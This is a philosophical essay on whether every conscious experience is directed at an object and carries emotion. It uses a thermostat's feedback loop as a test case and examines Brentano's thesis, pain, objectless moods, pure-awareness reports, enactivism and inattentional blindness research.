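# Is all consciousness directed and emotional, and do thermostats have intentional states?

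## The argument and the thermostat that tests it

Philosophers of mind have long studied two features of mental states. Some mental states feel like something to the person who has them, as a toothache does. Many are directed at something, as a worry is about next week's exam or a memory is about a particular beach. Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, made this directedness central to the theory of mind. Several recent philosophers and scientists also link consciousness to emotion. On the strongest version of their view, every conscious state has some emotional quality, even seeing a blank wall.

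One argument that all consciousness is directed and emotional has three premises: conscious states are directed at things, being directed at something is a matter of pursuing or caring about it, and a conscious creature feels its pursuits go well or badly. A household thermostat is a useful test of this reasoning because it also seems to be directed at something, the temperature set on its dial, and few people think it feels anything.

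### Experience, directedness, affect and regulation

A state is an experience if there is something it is like to be in it. Hearing a crash is an experience because the crash sounds some way to the hearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) contrasts experience with the sensing that goes on in dreamless sleep. A sleeper still senses where their limbs are and shifts them, but this sensing presumably doesn't feel like anything. Plants and simple artifacts may "sense" things in the same unfelt way.

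A state has aboutness when it is of or about something. PhilPapers' *Intentionality and Consciousness* gives the example of a desire for a cold beer, which is about the beer. Philosophers usually call aboutness intentionality and states that have it intentional states, though the term has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. Unlike ordinary physical relations, such as a road leading to a city, aboutness doesn't require its target to exist. Someone can want the beer in the fridge when the fridge is empty, or plan a trip to a city that was never built.

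Aim is a system's tendency towards some outcome. A houseplant on a windowsill grows towards the light, and if someone turns the pot round, the new growth bends back. The plant has an aim, whether or not anything in it is about the light. Aim and aboutness often occur together. A desire for a beer, for example, is about the beer and also leads the drinker to the fridge. But the belief that the fridge is empty seems to have aboutness without aim, since it is about the fridge and doesn't tend towards any outcome.

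The word "directedness" covers both, so they are easy to confuse. In a review of *How the Mind Uses the Brain*, a 2010 book by the philosophers Ralph Ellis and Natika Newton, Hanna explains intentionality as the conscious mind's directedness to acts, objects and other minds. Later he uses the word for goal-directedness or self-organization, the way the parts of a complex system serve the whole. A plant could have the second property without the first.

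Affect covers felt states that are good or bad for whoever has them, including emotions, moods, pleasures and pains. The relief of finding lost keys is an example. The valence of an affective state is whether it is positive or negative. In the argument, "emotion" means affect in this wide sense, so even a flicker of unease or mild interest would count.

Regulation means keeping a quantity steady by feedback, whether or not anyone feels anything. The cistern of a flush toilet regulates its water level with a float. When the water drops, the float drops and opens a valve; when the water rises again, the float rises and shuts the valve. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, an essay on regulation in living bodies, traces the mechanism to a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria built in the third century BC. Human bodies regulate their blood pressure by a similar but far more complicated loop,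 and most people never notice the corrections.

### How a thermostat works

Billman illustrates feedback with a thermostat and divides the loop into four parts: the quantity being controlled, a sensor, a comparator and an effector, which makes the correction. In a simple heating system, the quantity is the room's temperature and the effector is the heater. If someone turns the dial to 20 °C, that temperature becomes the set point, the value the system works to hold.

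The sensor measures the air temperature. The comparator compares this reading with the set point, and the difference is the error signal. If the set point is 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C, the room is two degrees too cold, and a switch turns the heater on.

The obvious rule would be to switch the heater on below 20 °C and off above it. In practice this works badly. Near the set point the smallest drift, or a little noise in the sensor, would flip the heater on and off many times over, and as the University of Edinburgh's *Operation of the Control Loop* points out, the switch would wear out. The course notes *Relay Control* give the standard cure, which is to leave a gap on either side of the set point. With a gap of half a degree each way, the rule becomes:

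- at 19.5 °C or below, turn the heater on;
- at 20.5 °C or above, turn the heater off;
- anywhere in between, leave the heater as it is.

On a cold morning the room is at 18 °C and the heater comes on. It stays on until the room reaches 20.5 °C, then stays off until the room cools to 19.5 °C. At 20 °C the heater may therefore be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last, which is the only thing the device holds in memory.

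The thermostat, heater and room form a feedback loop. The heater warms the air, the air warms the sensor, and the sensor's reading shuts off the heater, so each part of the chain is both a cause and an effect of the others. The loop steadies the temperature because more heat makes the room warmer, but a warmer room leads to less heat. Billman notes that this steadying kind of feedback, called negative feedback, always needs an odd number of such reversals, and this loop has one. If an electrician crossed the wires so that warmth turned the heater on, there would be none, and a warm room would keep getting warmer.

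If someone opens a window in January, the temperature falls faster than usual, the heater runs for longer, and (provided it is powerful enough) the room climbs back towards 20 °C. The thermostat has no information about the window and reacts only to errors that have already occurred. A more elaborate system could have a sensor on the window frame and turn on the heater before the room cooled, which engineers call feedforward. Still, the simple thermostat corrects for a wide range of disturbances that nobody listed in advance, which is why people so naturally describe it as having a goal. Billman himself describes negative feedback as seeking a goal. The computer scientist John McCarthy went further and claimed that thermostats have beliefs.

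### The argument in steps

The argument from directedness to emotion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every experience is directed at something.
2. Being directed at something involves pursuing it or caring about it.
3. A conscious being feels such pursuit as going well or badly.
4. So every experience carries affect.

When someone sees a coffee cup across a table, the experience is of the cup, as the first premise requires. According to the second premise, seeing it as a cup partly involves being ready to reach for it and drink, and therefore having some interest in what it offers. According to the third, the viewer feels how well that interest is being met, with a slight lift if the cup is full and within reach, or a slight letdown if it turns out to be empty. If all this is right, seeing the cup involves emotion from the start.

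The third premise has to mean that the feeling of how things are going is part of the directed experience and does not just accompany it. If the looking were one state and the letdown another that came after it, the looking could have been neutral, and the conclusion would not follow. The phrase "pursuing or caring" also matters, because caring about an outcome means, roughly, having something at stake in it, while pursuing it seems to require less. It is much more plausible that a thermostat pursues 20 °C than that it cares about it.

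The argument is a reconstruction that combines related views, which have different starting points and do not all reach its full conclusion. Ellis probably comes closest. He is an enactivist, meaning that he thinks creatures understand the world by acting on it or imagining that they do, and the coffee cup example is his. In *An Interview Regarding Enactivism* (Ellis and Maruszewski, 2024), he credits Newton with the central idea that consciousness needs both a felt side and a side that represents things. The feeling of being motivated to act supplies the first, and the ways the world resists the action supply the second. Ellis adds that when the world blocks an action, we feel the success or failure, and that feeling gives us information about the world. The publisher's abstract of his earlier book *Curious Emotions* (2005) is blunter, describing emotion as driving "all cognitive processes".

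Other theories in the family begin from evolution. In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) argue that experience originally signalled what was good or bad for an organism by being pleasant or unpleasant, and that experiences then came to matter to their subjects for their own sake. This is close in spirit to the third premise, but they leave the question of whether every experience has a valence to further research, so they don't draw the argument's conclusion. *Consciousness at sea* surveys such theories, including the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that a valenced experience works like a command to get more or less of that same experience. None of these theories starts from the claim that all experience is directed, so an objection to the numbered argument may not apply to some of them, or vice versa.

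### The problem the thermostat poses

A thermostat pursues a set point in the sense that it brings the room back towards 20 °C whenever the temperature strays. How serious a problem this is for the argument depends on how strongly one reads the second premise. If the premise means that being directed at something just is pursuing it or caring about it, then the thermostat has directed states. If it means only that directedness requires pursuit, the thermostat need not have directed states, but the defender must then explain what a person's pursuit has that the thermostat's lacks.

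If the defender grants that the thermostat has directed states, the next question is whether it also feels its pursuit going well at 20 °C and badly at 15 °C. The third premise covers only conscious beings, which seems to exclude the thermostat. But for Ellis and those who think like him, motivated pursuit is supposed to help explain why some creatures are conscious in the first place. They cannot simply say that the thermostat's pursuit goes unfelt because the thermostat is not conscious, since that would assume what they set out to explain.

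So most defenders say that the thermostat's pursuit lacks something. In a passage that Hanna quotes, Ellis and Newton distinguish living organisms from "merely mechanical" feedback systems such as thermostats. They also put "wanting" in quotation marks when they apply it to atoms, which tend towards electrical neutrality, and they distinguish this tendency from emotion that a creature can consciously feel. Moncoucy and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They write that a thermostat is sensitive to temperature, but that its reading does not depend on whether the temperature is pleasant to the thermostat.

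Most readers will agree that there is a difference here, but it is harder to say what the difference is. Saying that the thermostat does not care identifies what it lacks without describing it. A description has to exclude the thermostat while still including every creature and every experience that the argument is meant to cover. Ellis and Newton appeal to the way living things organize themselves and replace their own parts, while Moncoucy and colleagues appeal to a system's sensitivity to its own sensitivities. A machine might satisfy one of these proposals and fail the other.

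### Which depends on which

Discussions of this subject often treat two claims as one. The first is that consciousness requires directedness, so every experience is directed at something. The second is that directedness requires consciousness, or brings consciousness with it. Neither claim follows from the other, just as oxygen can be present without fire even though fire requires oxygen.

The first premise of the numbered argument is that consciousness requires directedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls philosophers "intentionalists" if they think the felt character of experience necessarily brings some aboutness with it, and "separatists" if they deny this. An intentionalist can accept that many unconscious things are directed too.

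Galen Strawson is among those who defend the opposite claim. His draft paper *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)* holds that beings incapable of experience are never in intentional states, although they may contain representations of things. *The Role of Valence in Intentionality* (Anderson, 2017) describes the wider dispute. According to functional theories, a state can be a belief about rain without any consciousness, so long as it keeps track of rain and functions as a belief in the system. On theories of "phenomenal intentionality", nothing is genuinely about anything without consciousness. Anderson explores a version that requires valenced consciousness, so that a creature incapable of feeling good or bad could not have beliefs. Even that version would not quite establish the numbered conclusion, which concerns what each of a creature's experiences contains rather than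 what the creature must be capable of feeling.

The principle that everything directed is conscious can lead to opposite conclusions about thermostats, depending on what one already believes. Someone convinced that thermostats feel nothing will infer that they have no directed states, and that their "pursuit" is a figure of speech. Someone equally convinced that thermostats have directed states will infer that they are conscious, however dimly. The principle alone gives no reason to keep one conviction over the other.

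Whiting, in *Consciousness and Emotion*, similarly separates the question of whether emotion needs consciousness from the question of whether consciousness needs emotion. If affect means felt states, then affect needs consciousness by definition. But the argument's conclusion is that consciousness needs affect, which is not true by definition. Whiting describes a creature that feels no pleasure when things go right and no sorrow when they go wrong. If we suppose that such a creature still sees and thinks, we can picture the conclusion being false.

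Even if experience and aboutness always occurred together, we still wouldn't know whether aboutness explains what experience is like or the other way round, and the PhilPapers summary lists this as a separate question. A philosopher who accepts only that consciousness requires directedness can consistently say that the thermostat is directed at 20 °C and feels nothing. One who also uses directed pursuit to explain feeling has to say why it does so in a person reaching for a cup but not in a thermostat heating a room.

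## Is every experience about something?

The first premise, that every experience is about something, fits seeing a coffee cup, because seeing is always seeing something. It is harder to apply to a toothache or a bad mood that arrives for no reason, since neither seems to be about anything. Some meditators also describe states in which nothing was present to them except being aware.

### Brentano's thesis and its descendants

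The premise that every experience is about something goes back to Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* of 1874. Brentano wanted to found a science of psychology, and to define its subject matter he looked for features that separate mental phenomena from physical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* lists six that he proposed, including that mental phenomena seem to take up no space and that we know them only by inner perception. The one that made him famous is that every mental phenomenon has an object. For example, whenever someone hears or hates, there is something they hear or hate.

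Brentano called this "intentional inexistence", a term that has misled many readers. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, points out that the "in" means "inside" and has little to do with things that don't exist. The sound exists in the hearing of it. Brentano's students soon saw a difficulty. If the object of a thought is inside the thought, two people thinking about Paris are thinking about two different things. But if the object is the city itself, a thought about a golden mountain has no object. Brentano protested that he had never meant the first view, since someone who promises to marry promises to marry a real person, not a mental object. He later described thinking of something as almost a relation, except that only the thinker has to exist. According to the Stanford entry, this renames the difficulty more than it solves it.

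Brentano's thesis combines two claims, that everything mental has aboutness and that nothing else does. Thermostats are possible counterexamples to the second claim, and so are plants that turn towards the light, which some philosophers count as having a primitive kind of aboutness. The first premise needs only part of the claim that everything mental has aboutness, because it covers experiences but not other mental states, such as the beliefs of someone fast asleep.

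The modern defenders of the claim that every experience is about something are called intentionalists. Weak intentionalists hold only this claim, so they can add that some experiences also have qualia, meaning raw feels that belong to the experience and point to nothing beyond it. Strong intentionalists deny that there are qualia and hold that what an experience represents fixes what it is like, so two experiences that represent exactly the same things cannot feel different. Philosophers draw the line between weak and strong in slightly different places. Crane (2003), in *The Intentional Structure of Consciousness*, counts a view as strong if it has no room for qualia, even if it holds that what an experience is like depends on how it represents things as well as on what it represents.

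Kind (2013), an opponent of the strong form, explains its appeal in *The Case Against Representationalism About Moods*, observing that most philosophers expect a physical explanation of aboutness sooner or later. If aboutness in turn explained what experience is like, they would have an answer to the "hard problem" of why brain processes feel like anything at all. Strong intentionalists also appeal to the philosopher Gilbert Harman's observation about vision. If you look at a tree and try to attend to your seeing instead of to the tree, you seem to find only more features of the tree, its greenness and its shape. Philosophers describe such an experience as transparent.

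The argument about emotion needs only weak intentionalism. But a single experience about nothing would refute both forms, which is why so much of the debate concerns a few possible counterexamples.

### Pain

It sounds odd to ask someone with a sore ankle what their pain is about, and much of the case for treating pain as a bare sensation rests on that oddness. *The Intentionality of Pleasures and other Feelings, a Brentanian Approach* (2012) quotes Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who argued that "I feel a pain" has the same grammatical form as "I see a tree", but that the tree is distinct from the seeing, whereas to feel a pain is just to be pained. John Searle, a more recent philosopher, contrasts being conscious of a pain with being conscious of a knock at the door. The knock is something beyond the experience, and he thinks the pain is not.

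Crane agrees that "about" is an awkward word for pain, but he thinks little follows from that. It is more natural to ask where a pain is than what it is about. An ache in the hand feels as if it is in the hand, and to concentrate on the ache you have to concentrate on the hand. So he takes pain to be a way of being aware of one's body, and in this case the object of that awareness is the hand.

Crane then checks pain for two features that he expects of any state that is about something. The first is that the object may not exist. When amputees feel pain in a missing limb, they feel their body extending further than it really does, rather than a pain in the empty space beyond the stump. The second, which Crane calls "aspectual shape" after Searle, is that the object always appears in one way rather than another. Someone who doesn't know that they have a liver can still have a pain in it, which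 they feel only as a pain "over here".

A defender of bare sensation could say that a pain is a sensation about nothing, accompanied by a belief about where it comes from. Crane has a good reply. Beliefs give way to evidence, so a person who becomes convinced that pains are in the brain will change their belief about where their toothache is, but it will still feel as if it is in the tooth. In a footnote that Crane quotes, Searle himself makes the significant concession that the felt location of a pain is about something, since in a phantom limb it can be mistaken.

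Voltolini (2013), in *The Mark of the Mental*, tries to keep the bare sensation without the belief. He compares a pain's location to the bend in an oar half under water. We can't help seeing the oar as bent, even though we know it is straight. Similarly, he thinks, we can't help taking a pain to be somewhere, but this doesn't make the pain an awareness of that place. He also imagines a laser, fired from a point in mid-air, that stimulates someone's brain so that they feel pain at that point, where there is no body part, not even a phantom one. His other case is real. A pain can migrate, say from a toe to a finger, and we think of it as the same pain throughout. Crane believes that a pain's object is part of what makes it the pain it is, so he seems forced to say that there were two pains.

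The oar is a strange example for Voltolini to choose, because seeing a straight oar as bent is a textbook case of an experience that gets its object wrong, and only a state with aboutness can get anything wrong. The pain in mid-air also seems to be somewhere, so the sufferer is apparently aware of a place, even if no part of the body is there. Voltolini anticipates this answer and objects that a pain would then change its object whenever the sufferer crossed the room. That doesn't seem to be a serious problem, since the view from a moving train keeps changing its object and is still one continuous experience. Migrating pains do count against Crane's further claim that the object determines which pain it is, but he could drop that claim and keep the rest. Weak intentionalism therefore survives the dispute over pain fairly well.

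Pain is harder to explain for strong intentionalism, which also has to account for the hurting. Michael Tye, one of its best-known defenders, proposes that a pain represents damage to the body. Crane objects that many pains don't seem like damage to the person feeling them. Tye answers that someone can represent damage without having the concept of it, just as they can see a shade of red without having a name for it. Crane replies that if Tye means the nervous system carries signals about damaged tissue, those signals could occur without the person feeling anything, and they don't explain why pain feels the way it does. If Tye instead means that the person is aware of the damage, as they are aware of the shade of red, Crane thinks his original objection still applies.

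Crane's own solution is to treat hurting as a way of being aware of an ankle, just as seeing and hearing are different ways of being aware of the same aeroplane. He avoids qualia, so by his own definition he is still a strong intentionalist. But he has given up the idea that what an experience represents fixes what it is like, since an ache and an itch could be awareness of the same patch of skin. The badness of the pain, which is what matters for an argument about emotion, then belongs to how the ankle feels and not to the ankle itself.

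### Moods with no particular object

Suppose a woman wakes up anxious, though nobody is ill and she has nothing due. When a friend asks what she is anxious about, she says, "Nothing, I just feel anxious." Searle thinks such a person is right that her anxiety has no object. Even some intentionalists find such cases hard. Kind notes that Fred Dretske qualified his claim that all mental facts are facts about representation with "plus or minus a bit", because he didn't know what to say about a general feeling of depression.

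Her answer to the friend doesn't settle the question, though. People often can't say what is on their minds, and "nothing in particular" may be different from "nothing". But an intentionalist can't assume that whatever caused the mood is its object, because the two can differ. Crane gives the example of a man who fears the dog in front of him because another dog frightened him as a child. A drug might make someone hate a person who has nothing to do with the drug.

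Intentionalists have made several suggestions about what her anxiety could be about:

- **The world in general.** Everything seems threatening to her, and the mood is about the whole of it.
- **Herself.** Crane points out that we can be anxious for ourselves or for someone else. She is anxious for herself, which for Crane means regarding the world as a place that may turn out badly for her.
- **One thing after another.** The mood settles on the phone, then on the post, then on the noise upstairs.
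- **Her body.** Tye suggests that a mood registers a departure from the body's normal balance.
- **A property that belongs to nothing.** Angela Mendelovici, a more recent intentionalist, thinks that fear of a snake represents the snake as scary. A free-floating mood represents the scariness on its own. She compares it to the colour of the ink in a highlighter, as opposed to the words that someone has highlighted.

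The standard suggestion is that moods are about the world, and Bordini (2017), in *Not in the Mood for Intentionalism*, raises a dilemma for it. If every mood is plainly about the world, it is unclear why anybody thought moods were a problem. If some moods are not, then a depression in which the world seems awful differs from one in which a person merely feels low, and the theory has only one kind of content to explain two kinds of feeling. The first half of the dilemma is less convincing than the second. People easily overlook a feature that is present in everything they experience, much as they stop hearing a fridge until it switches off. An intentionalist can therefore say that all moods are about the world and that some people haven't noticed. But the same intentionalist should then be more cautious about relying on introspection elsewhere, including for the observation about the tree.

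Voltolini also objects that mental states can be about things that don't exist, but he doesn't see how anyone could be depressed about a world that doesn't exist. Nor does he see how a depressed person could fail to recognise the world as the same thing they encounter in other states of mind. The first requirement is too strict, because the thought that the universe is very old is clearly about the universe, although nobody could have it if the universe didn't exist. On the second point, Crane says that the same world may seem bleak in one mood and threatening in another, which is just the kind of difference he has in mind.

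Tye's suggestion about the body fits some states better than others. Kind compares a flash of anger at another driver with several days of irritability. When angry, she feels her face flush, her heart race and her hands tremble. When irritable, she feels on edge and ready to snap, but she is hardly aware of her body. So even if the mood represents her body's condition, that seems to be a small part of what the mood is like.

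Mendelovici's proposal has the advantage of fitting what the woman says, because it allows her mood to represent something without having an object. Bordini thinks it is the best option intentionalists have, but asks why anyone should believe it. Mendelovici argues that when we fear a snake, the scariness seems to belong to the snake, so the fear represents it, and that since the same quality occurs in an anxious mood, the mood must represent it too. Bordini replies that a quality can play different roles in different settings. Being tall helps basketball players score, but it doesn't follow that it helps table tennis players. To learn what these qualities are in general, we have to count moods as evidence too, and in moods the qualities don't seem to belong to anything outside the experience. Bordini concludes that introspection gives no support to Mendelovici's view and perhaps some evidence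 against it.

Crane's best argument is against the view that some moods aren't about anything. If some anxiety is about nothing, then what makes it anxiety must be a quale. Philosophers who believe in qualia usually allow that they could be switched around, so that grass looks to one person as ripe tomatoes look to another. Someone's contentment could then feel exactly as the woman's anxiety does. This is hard to make sense of, and Crane takes it as a reason to reject qualia for moods. But a believer in undirected moods could reject the comparison with colour. Perhaps the feeling of anxiety is unpleasant by its nature, and so could never be how contentment feels, even though it isn't about anything. Crane gives too little support for his inference that a feeling that isn't about anything is only accidentally connected with anxiety.

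Kind is willing to grant that every mood is about something, but she denies that what a mood is about determines how it feels. An elated woman walks past a shabby shop, a grumpy neighbour and an overflowing bin, and all of them seem wonderful to her. If her mood is about each of these in turn, its content keeps changing, but her elation can stay the same. The feeling can also change while the content stays the same. When a new father's elation deepens as he rocks his daughter to sleep, Kind doubts that the baby, or the world, must seem any rosier to him. Kind also finds that moods are not transparent. When she attends to her own elation, she focuses on what it is like to be elated, not on her surroundings or her body.

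Some readers will feel that the baby does seem rosier, and there is no obvious way to settle who is right. Still, the strong form requires feeling and content to match exactly in every case, which looks unlikely for moods. The weak form requires only that every mood have some object. There are several candidates, and the woman's own situation in the world seems the most natural. Nobody has shown that all of them fail, or proved that every mood has an object.

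### Awareness with nothing in it

Contemplative traditions have long described a state of "pure awareness", in which a person is aware, but not of any thing, thought or feeling. If such states occur, they seem, unlike pain and moods, to be counterexamples to the claim that every experience is about something.

The largest body of reports comes from *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)* (Gamma and Metzinger, 2021). Between January and April 2020, Gamma and Metzinger ran an online survey in five languages. Metzinger, a philosopher, emailed committed meditators and asked them to share the link, and the two then advertised through meditation groups and social media. The survey asked whether people had ever had an experience of pure awareness, and 2,257 (91.5%) of the 2,466 who answered said yes. People who had never had the experience had less reason to take part, so the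 figure doesn't measure how common it is, even among meditators.

Those who said yes had to choose a single experience and answer 92 questions about it, mostly by moving a slider between 0 and 100. Of the survey's 3,627 responses, 1,403 were complete enough to use. Gamma and Metzinger then looked for groups of questions whose answers tended to rise and fall together. They settled on twelve groups, which account for 44% of the variation in the answers. To check reliability, they had asked twice, in almost the same words, whether the experience had a non-visual "radiance". Only about half of the participants gave two answers within ten points of each other, so the individual ratings are rough.

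The survey is weaker evidence for contentless experience than its subject suggests. Gamma and Metzinger deliberately allowed for pure awareness that occurs alongside other things, and two of their twelve groups concern thoughts and feelings, and perceptions of the body and of space. Someone could answer yes to the opening question while remembering a walk in the woods. Their "full-absorption episodes" are more relevant. They define these as experiences in which awareness itself is the only thing the person can report later. But a person who later remembers only being aware may have been aware of nothing else, or may have forgotten the rest.

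The same problem is worse for reports from sleep, since people forget most of what happens to them at night. Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues (2022), in *Nothingness Is All There Is*, studied "objectless awareness" during sleep with micro-phenomenology, an interview method that helps people describe a single experience in detail. This method suits an elusive experience better than sliders do, but it still depends on memory. *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience* discusses "white dreams", in which sleepers wake with the sense of having dreamt but can't say what about. It is unclear whether these dreams have faint content or almost none. The paper finds better evidence for a near-absence of content in lucid dreams without images, and in the "clear light sleep" that some Tibetan Buddhists train for, which practitioners describe as very clear and not at all dull.

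Even if some of these people remember correctly, their experiences may still have had an object. One account of an imageless dream mentions peace and silence, and a person can notice silence, as when a neighbour's music stops. An experience of emptiness also differs from an experience that has no object. Gamma and Metzinger admit that one of their questions may confuse the two, because it asks about "emptiness, a vacuum, or a void", and a void could just be a large dark space.

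Another possible object is time. *Consciousness Without Content*, a 2020 review, discusses a proposal that dreamless sleep can include a bare experience of time, a "now" with nothing in it. The proposal's supporters say this experience isn't about anything, though an intentionalist might answer that it is about the present moment. That answer wouldn't work for the simplest experiences if, as Gamma and Metzinger's working hypothesis holds, they lack any sense of time. Classical Indian schools disagreed about objectless experience long before the questionnaires. Nyaya rejected mental states without an object, while Advaita accepted them and held that consciousness continues through dreamless sleep.

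The remaining candidate for an object is awareness itself. Meditators often say that the awareness knew itself, and Gamma and Metzinger asked about this directly. Brentano thought that every mental act has itself as a secondary object, so when we hear a note we are also incidentally aware of hearing it. But he thought that every act has a primary object too, in this case the note. Pure awareness doesn't fit this account, because it would be like the awareness of hearing without the hearing or the note.

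*The Intentionality of Pleasures* argues against the idea that a feeling can have only itself as its object. Such a feeling would be an "empty loop", presenting nothing except the fact that it presents itself, so nothing could make one loop a pleasure and another a tickle. This is persuasive about pleasure, but it doesn't carry over to pure awareness. If there is only one kind of pure awareness, nothing has to distinguish it from other kinds, and "empty loop" is a reasonable description of what some meditators report.

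### How far the word "object" can stretch

The possible objects of experience so far include an ankle, a spot in mid-air, the whole world, unattached scariness, silence and awareness itself. If intentionalists add another object for every new example, they can never be wrong, but only because "every experience is about something" then rules nothing out. Crane sees the danger that the dispute will become one about terminology, and he intends his two marks to prevent that.

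In *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality*, Oreffo (2019) defends the thesis that everything mental has aboutness. He warns against defining aboutness as directedness, because a falling stone is directed towards the earth's centre but isn't about it. Instead, he starts from clear cases, such as seeing the rain or believing that it is raining, and defines aboutness as whatever feature of those states makes us call them "of" or "about" something. This definition leaves open whether a mood has the same feature.

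Pain and the Sunday anxiety fit Crane's marks much better than awareness of awareness does. Pain can have an object that doesn't exist, and it presents its object in one way rather than another. The Sunday anxiety presents the woman's situation as threatening when she may be safe, so it too can get something wrong. Awareness of awareness is its own object, so its object can't fail to exist. And if it consists only of being aware, it seems unable to present itself wrongly. One could still call the awareness an object, but it would have very little in common with a cup or an ankle.

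So the strong form of the first premise probably fails for moods, and holds for pain only if the manner of awareness counts as well as its object. The weak form is plausible for perception and pain, and defensible for moods. A defender of the argument could make an exception for pure awareness, but then the conclusion is only that almost every experience involves affect, and a critic will ask what the exceptions have instead. Or they could accept awareness as its own object and keep the word "every", but the second premise would then have to cover this minimal kind of directedness too, which makes it harder to believe. Someone looking at a full cup of coffee might easily want or pursue something, but it is much harder to see what they could be pursuing in a state where, by their own account, there was nothing to want.

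## Does being about something require caring about something?

According to the second premise, being directed at something involves pursuing it or caring about it. Suppose a woman waiting for a late train notices a brown stain on the wall across the tracks. Her experience is about the stain, but she doesn't seem to want anything from it. If the premise is true, she must still be pursuing or caring about something, and this must be part of what makes her experience about the stain.

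Ellis and Newton offer the most developed case for the premise. They accept the enactivist idea that creatures understand things through possible actions. They add that a creature prepares those actions because it needs or wants something, which would mean that even an idle glance starts from a motive.

### Seeing what one could do

Ellis (2014), in *Enactivism and the New Teleology*, borrows the psychologist J. J. Gibson's term "affordances" for the actions an object makes possible. On this view, infants sort things by whether they can suck them, throw them and so on, and an adult who sees a chair as a chair imagines sitting on it, usually without noticing.

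Newton adds an account of how this imagining leads to perception. A need first sets the creature looking for things that might matter to it. As the creature prepares to act, it forms expectations about what it will see and feel, and these expectations amount to faint images. The creature sees an object if signals from its eyes match the images, and otherwise merely pictures something absent. Ellis calls the match "resonance" and thinks stronger resonance makes an experience more vivid.

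Ellis and Maruszewski discuss a condition called utilization behaviour, in which people can't help using the things they see. A patient who sees a cup picks it up and drinks from it, and one who sees a bed lies down on it. According to Ellis, we all prepare such actions when we see things, but these patients lack the frontal-lobe inhibition that normally stops the preparation from becoming movement.

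This makes it plausible that seeing a cup often involves getting ready to drink, but it doesn't show which comes first. A patient might see the cup in the ordinary way and then be unable to resist it. Prinz, in *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, points out that orthodox theories already allow for this, since they hold that we see a hammer and the sight then brings grasping to mind by association.

Ellis and Newton also draw on the twentieth-century French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that we perceive with the whole body. In passages that Ellis quotes, Merleau-Ponty writes that "it is necessary to 'look' in order to see." He describes looking in expectation of a sensation and then giving his body over to the particular way that blue or red fills space. When he reads the word "warm" and feels a kind of warmth, he takes this to be his body preparing for heat.

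Vision clearly involves some aiming, since the eyes have to turn towards a thing, focus on it and follow it if it moves. But preparing for heat isn't the same as wanting it, and people also brace themselves for things they would much rather avoid. Merleau-Ponty's descriptions are better evidence that perceiving involves bodily aiming than that it involves caring. In *The Role of the Affective Sphere in the Emergence of Concrete Consciousness*, Marosan (2025) draws on the earlier phenomenologist Edmund Husserl to argue for the stronger claim, that consciousness "cannot be concrete without emotions".

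### Acting and reacting

Ellis brings caring into his theory by distinguishing acting from reacting. A billiard ball only reacts, because it moves when something hits it. An organism acts, because its own needs prompt it to move and it then uses whatever it finds around it. But every movement an organism makes also has physical causes, so an action can look like just a complicated reaction.

Ellis answers that some systems organize themselves, rearranging or replacing their own parts to keep an overall pattern going. A brain can recover from a stroke, for example, because healthy neurons take over the work of dead ones. The pattern doesn't depend on any particular group of neurons. A thermostat adjusts to the temperature of the room, but it stops working if someone removes its sensor. So, Ellis writes, it doesn't "care" whether it reaches its objective, even in a sense of "care" that doesn't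 require consciousness.

Okwo (2008), in *How the Effect of Emotion on the Selectivity of Attention*, contrasts the thermostat with a warm-blooded animal. A cold animal shivers and adjusts many other activities at the same time, and it may die if the adjustments fail. The parts of a thermostat don't compensate for one another in this way. In a passage that Hanna quotes, Ellis and Newton go further and exclude even a sophisticated robot that replaces its own broken parts, because they think it is regulated from outside and merely reacts. Whether self-maintenance can justify these distinctions is a separate question.

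"Caring" in this sense need not involve feeling. Ellis says that human bodies purposefully regulate their heartbeat without our awareness, and that a human embryo has purposes before it is conscious. It is also hard to say what regulating a heartbeat would be about. The distinction between acting and reacting may therefore separate organisms from thermostats, but it doesn't connect an organism's purposes with the things its experiences are about. Ellis relies on evidence about perception to make that connection.

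Ellis's most recent statement of the theory, *The central role of emotion-driven self-organization in consciousness* (2025), puts more weight on the brain's capacity to rewire itself. He proposes self-organization as the link between two mostly separate lines of research. Neuroscientists have studied how emotional regions deep in the brain influence this rewiring, including in the cortex, while philosophers and cognitive theorists have studied how emotion drives the imagining of actions. If Ellis is right, emotion does much to shape the brain a person sees with. But emotion could shape someone's vision without being present in each thing they see, just as years of danger may sharpen a soldier's hearing without making every sound frightening.

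### Does motivation come before seeing?

Ellis's simplest evidence is the well-established finding that people perceive things more readily when they expect them. This only shows that expectation helps. People also see things they didn't expect, such as a deer on the motorway.

Okwo gets a stronger argument from inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. He describes experiments by the psychologists Mack and Rock in which participants judged which arm of a cross was longer while a small image appeared nearby for about a fifth of a second. Most of them didn't see the image, and they did no better than chance when asked to pick it out from several alternatives. People with no task saw it easily.

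Ellis infers from this that nobody is conscious of anything without attending to it. Directing attention is an action, and actions need motives, so Ellis concludes that consciousness needs motives too. Okwo adds that people did notice some images, including a smiling face, which suggests that emotional importance affects what we notice.

The first step of this reasoning now looks doubtful. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, participants compared the arms of a cross while a red line appeared to one side. Of those shown the line, 28.6% said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. Nartker and colleagues then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. If they had seen nothing, about half should have guessed correctly, but 63.6% did. In a later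 experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

Nartker and colleagues also showed some participants no extra object and asked them the same question. By comparing the two groups, they worked out that people lean towards answering "no", perhaps because they are unsure whether what they saw counts as unusual. So participants in the classic experiments may often have answered "no" because they weren't sure enough to say "yes".

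These results mean that Ellis can't treat "I didn't notice" as "I had no experience of it". But they don't prove that the participants consciously saw the line. They would score 63.6% if about a quarter of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, and some of that knowledge could have been unconscious. Whether consciousness requires attention remains an open question. The philosopher Christopher Mole argues that Mack and Rock's research fails to show that it does, while *Constructing Experience*, a survey of research on expectation and attention, finds the evidence strongly in favour.

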